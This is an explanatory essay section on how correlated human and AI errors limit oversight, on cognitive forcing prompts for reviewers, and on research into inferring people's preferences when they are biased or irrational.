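People usually notice a mistake because they would have given a different answer. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 wrong. Two reviewers, Asha and Ben, answer the same questions on their own, and each also gets 20 wrong. Asha's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, so she is wrong on 4 of the 20 questions it got wrong and 16 of the 80 it got right. Ben thinks more like the AI, and 15 of his 20 mistakes are on questions it also got wrong.

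| | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's own mistakes | 20 | 20 |
| Mistakes shared with the AI | 4 | 15 |
| AI mistakes the reviewer disagrees with | 16 | 5 |
| Right answers the reviewer disagrees with | 16 | 5 |
| Answers the reviewer agrees with | 68 | 90 |

Asha and Ben are equally accurate, but Asha has a chance to catch 16 of the AI's mistakes and Ben only 5. Ben would also find the AI easier to predict and would probably trust it more, because it agrees with him 90% of the time.

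Half of Asha's 32 disagreements with the AI are false alarms, and she can't tell which half. If she overrode the AI every time they disagreed, the final answers would be exactly as accurate as her own. To benefit from the disagreements, she needs a way to settle them, such as a second test or a closer look.

People's mistakes overlap with those of real AI systems. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In the procedure they studied, a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides whenever they disagree. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person was wrong, but rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. If people's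 mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, we would expect the second figure to be at least as high as the first, because one person had already got those cases right.

This does not show that people and the AI reasoned alike. The second person did about as well as chance on these cases, so many of them may just have been hard for anyone.

Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with the usual one, in which a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. With the usual procedure, people who disagreed with wrong advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, but those who disagreed with correct advice switched to it only 34% of the time. Because the AI was right in 77% of cases, separate judgements were more accurate overall, by about 4.5 percentage points. However, they let through more of the AI's mistakes, which would matter to a hospital where following wrong advice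 does much more harm than ignoring correct advice.

A machine can learn people's mistakes even if nobody designs it to reason like a person. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this will happen when developers train AI on flawed human judgements. If the people who judge the AI's work all overlook the same kind of error, training will not remove it, and later reviewers will probably overlook it too. The paper also predicts that AI will make some "alien mistakes".

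*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes prompting a language model to make forecasts that err in the opposite direction from people's, which is the reverse of error likeness. If the true probability of an event is 60% and people say 50%, a forecast of 70% would make the average correct. The model would need information about which way people tend to err, so research on human error could help without anyone building those errors into a machine.

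### Asking people to think again

If people make mistakes because they stop at the first possibility, a prompt to consider others might help them catch an AI's errors. Designers have tested many such prompts, called "cognitive forcing", which make people stop and think before they accept an AI's answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, for one-off decisions, cognitive forcing works more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, and they were especially ineffective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

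*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of prompt given to people reviewing an AI's work. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One prompt was to identify what the plan took for granted. The other was to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, which is closer to imagining an alternative possibility. Participants saw one prompt, both or neither.

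People who got only the "what if" prompt accepted flawed work most often, and people who got only the prompt about assumptions accepted it least often. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one, and neither group clearly differed from people who saw no prompt. Participants still considered the "what if" prompt more helpful.

Even this result is uncertain. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the prompt about assumptions was linked to less accurate feedback than no prompt. The adjusted analysis also reversed their finding about which tasks people did better on, so they may have coded right and wrong answers the wrong way round. Until someone resolves the conflict, this study is not a sound basis for choosing either prompt.

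Better evidence supports more specific help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people saw answers from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources, or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people accepted fewer wrong answers after seeing reasons the AI might be mistaken.

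A source gives people something to check, an inconsistency shows that something must be wrong, and the message about the apartment told people where to look, whereas a general prompt to think again leaves people to find the problem on their own. *AI Watchdog* describes a similar pattern in five earlier studies, where explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong answers only when checking an answer took less effort than working it out themselves.

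The need to notice mistakes therefore counts against the first view when copying human reasoning also copies its errors. It supports the second view when designers know what people will overlook and can point it out. It supports the third view when people can check an answer without relying on their own judgement, as mathematicians do with Lean.

### What an override means

After a person tries to correct a mistake, the system has to work out what they wanted. Many methods for doing this assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning they usually choose what they prefer but sometimes slip at random. People also make systematic mistakes, and a system that treats these as preferences can misjudge what the person wanted.

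Suppose an app plans Alice's lunch and recommends a vegetarian café three days in a row. On the first two days, the route passes a donut shop, and Alice overrides the app and buys donuts. On the third day, the route avoids the shop, and she eats at the café. At first, the app considers it equally likely that she prefers the café or the donuts. It assumes that she picks her favourite 80% of the time, wherever she walks. The chance of seeing these three choices is then:

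- 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 if she prefers the café
- 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if she prefers donuts

The app calculates a 0.128 ÷ (0.128 + 0.032) = 80% chance that she prefers donuts, and it might start sending her to the shop.

Now suppose the app allows for temptation. It assumes that when Alice passes the shop, she buys donuts 70% of the time if she prefers the café and 90% of the time if she prefers donuts. The chances become:

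- 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.392 if she prefers the café
- 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162 if she prefers donuts

The same three choices now suggest a 71% chance that she prefers the café. The app should keep recommending it and choose a route that avoids the shop.

The numbers are invented, but the example follows *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015). The paper models temptation by dividing a reward's value by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* is how much the person discounts the future. If *k* is 1 and the delay is in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55. But $100 in 30 days is worth about 3.2 and $110 in 31 days about 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind when the day comes. Similarly, Alice can set out for the café but give in when she reaches the donuts.

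Evans and colleagues' program considers many combinations of preferences, false beliefs and levels of temptation. In one test, a person chose donuts two times out of three, and the program assigned a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café. A version that left out temptation inferred that they preferred donuts.

The researchers also asked 120 people to explain similar behaviour. Two groups first saw someone choose the café on earlier trips. One group then saw the person head for the café but end up in the donut shop, and rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation. When the other group saw the person take a longer route that avoided the shop, they rated avoiding temptation as the best explanation. The program therefore interprets these choices much as people do, although people could also be wrong about what someone else wants.

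### Behaviour that fits any goal

Evans and colleagues told their program which biases to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a system can't work out a person's goals and biases from behaviour alone, however much of it the system observes.

They divide a person into two parts. The reward function, *R*, assigns each action its value to the person. The planner, *p*, turns these values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Anyone else can observe only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*).

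For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. To prove this, take a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is. Alice's lunches are therefore compatible with wanting donuts, wanting vegetables or wanting to stay at home. Watching her for longer would not help, because the result holds even if an observer knows what she would do in every situation.

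When several explanations fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. They argue that the simplest explanations of Alice's behaviour include three absurd ones:

- She wants nothing and would behave this way whatever she wanted.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment.
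- She wants to avoid whatever she does, and fails every time.

A realistic explanation, in which she prefers the café but sometimes gives in to temptation, needs a longer program. Its opposite is about as simple. If −*R* reverses all her goals and −*p* is a planner that pursues the reverse of whatever goals it receives, then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). Someone who pursues a goal imperfectly therefore behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and is very bad at pursuing it. These results about simplicity are less firm than the first proof, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

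People still understand one another's goals, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which they do not get from observation alone. A designer has to build some of these into the system, and one might be that people who regret a choice probably did not want it. Asking Alice what she wants would not avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and the app would have to assume she means what she says.

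With suitable assumptions, a system can learn a lot from imperfect people. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions in which a person balances two kinds of mistake. For example, a doctor who treats patients whenever their risk of a disease is above 20% presumably thinks that missing a case is four times as bad as treating a healthy person (0.8 ÷ 0.2). Patients who are clearly ill reveal little about this balance, because almost any doctor would treat them. The paper shows that uncertain cases make preferences easier to learn, and that a system can sometimes identify those preferences exactly even when the person's decisions are not the best ones.

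Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a problem for the part of the third view that relies on data alone. Even if Centaur, the language model trained on psychology experiments, could one day predict every choice people make, researchers would still need a further assumption to identify which choices were mistakes.

### The cost of a wrong model

No designer will have a perfect model of human biases, so it matters how much harm an imperfect model does. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with different biases and had a program infer their goals. When the program treated a biased person as rational apart from random errors, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. It did better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it did not know exactly how strong the bias was.

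When the program had the right model, some biases helped it. In one driving example, a driver who plans far ahead behaves the same way whether or not they care about speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if they care about speed and stays in lane if they don't, so their mistake reveals what they want. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can check the program's answer against a real person's true goals.

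Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examined what happens when the model is only slightly wrong. They proved that even a tiny error can lead to a very wrong conclusion about a person's goals. But they had to construct that error deliberately, around the exact actions that the program observed. Under further assumptions, they proved a reassuring limit:

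*average squared error in the inferred goal* ≤ (2 ÷ *c*) × *error in the model of the person*

Here *c* is larger when people's actions depend more sharply on their goals. Halving the error in the model halves this limit. The main assumption is roughly that people respond to their goals in a consistent direction. For instance, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more appealing.

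Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing lunar lander and had a program infer where each player meant to land. Players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. A program that assumed expert play could easily mistake the crash site for the target. The program's estimates improved steadily as the researchers made its model of the players more realistic.

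A system could also try to learn people's biases from their behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found that this can work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the learning method required a less exact calculation of how people plan, and the harm from this outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. The paper recommends combining data with what researchers already know about human biases.

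The best-supported way to interpret corrections, then, is to use psychology as a description of people, as the second view does, but to build that description into the machine as well as the design of its display. Cognitive models from the first view could provide the description, just as a model of forgetting let the robot decide when someone needed a reminder.

### Language models expect people to be rational

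Language models learn from a great deal of text about people, so they might already allow for human biases. Liu, Geng and colleagues tested this with 9,831 choices between gambles in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024). By their standard, a perfectly rational person always picks the gamble with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability. For example, a 60% chance of $100 has an expected value of $60, so this person would choose it over a certain $50, though many real people would take the $50.

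When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions correlated with this rule at 0.94, while people's actual choices correlated with it at only 0.48. When it was asked about monkeys instead, it predicted less rational behaviour, and its answers were closer to what people did.

The researchers then tested how language models interpret choices. In an earlier experiment, people had ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each choice showed that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs. Both rankings were close to the one that follows from assuming the chooser was rational.

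All of these models date from 2024, and there is little later evidence. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* (2025) reports a newer study, which also found that AI systems overestimate how rational and strategic people are. Other recent work examines the choices language models make themselves, which may differ from the choices they predict people will make. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models choose the option with the highest expected gain unless told otherwise. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models answer questions about preferences more like people do, but often answer questions about beliefs rationally.

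If language models and people both assume that others are rational, a person checking how a model interpreted a correction may miss its mistake, just as Ben misses the mistakes he shares with the AI. But people do allow for some biases. Evans and colleagues' participants easily recognised temptation when they saw someone stop at a donut shop, so people would probably notice if an app mistook Alice's weakness for a preference. They may be less likely to notice such a mistake when the bias is unfamiliar or when nothing in the situation suggests it.
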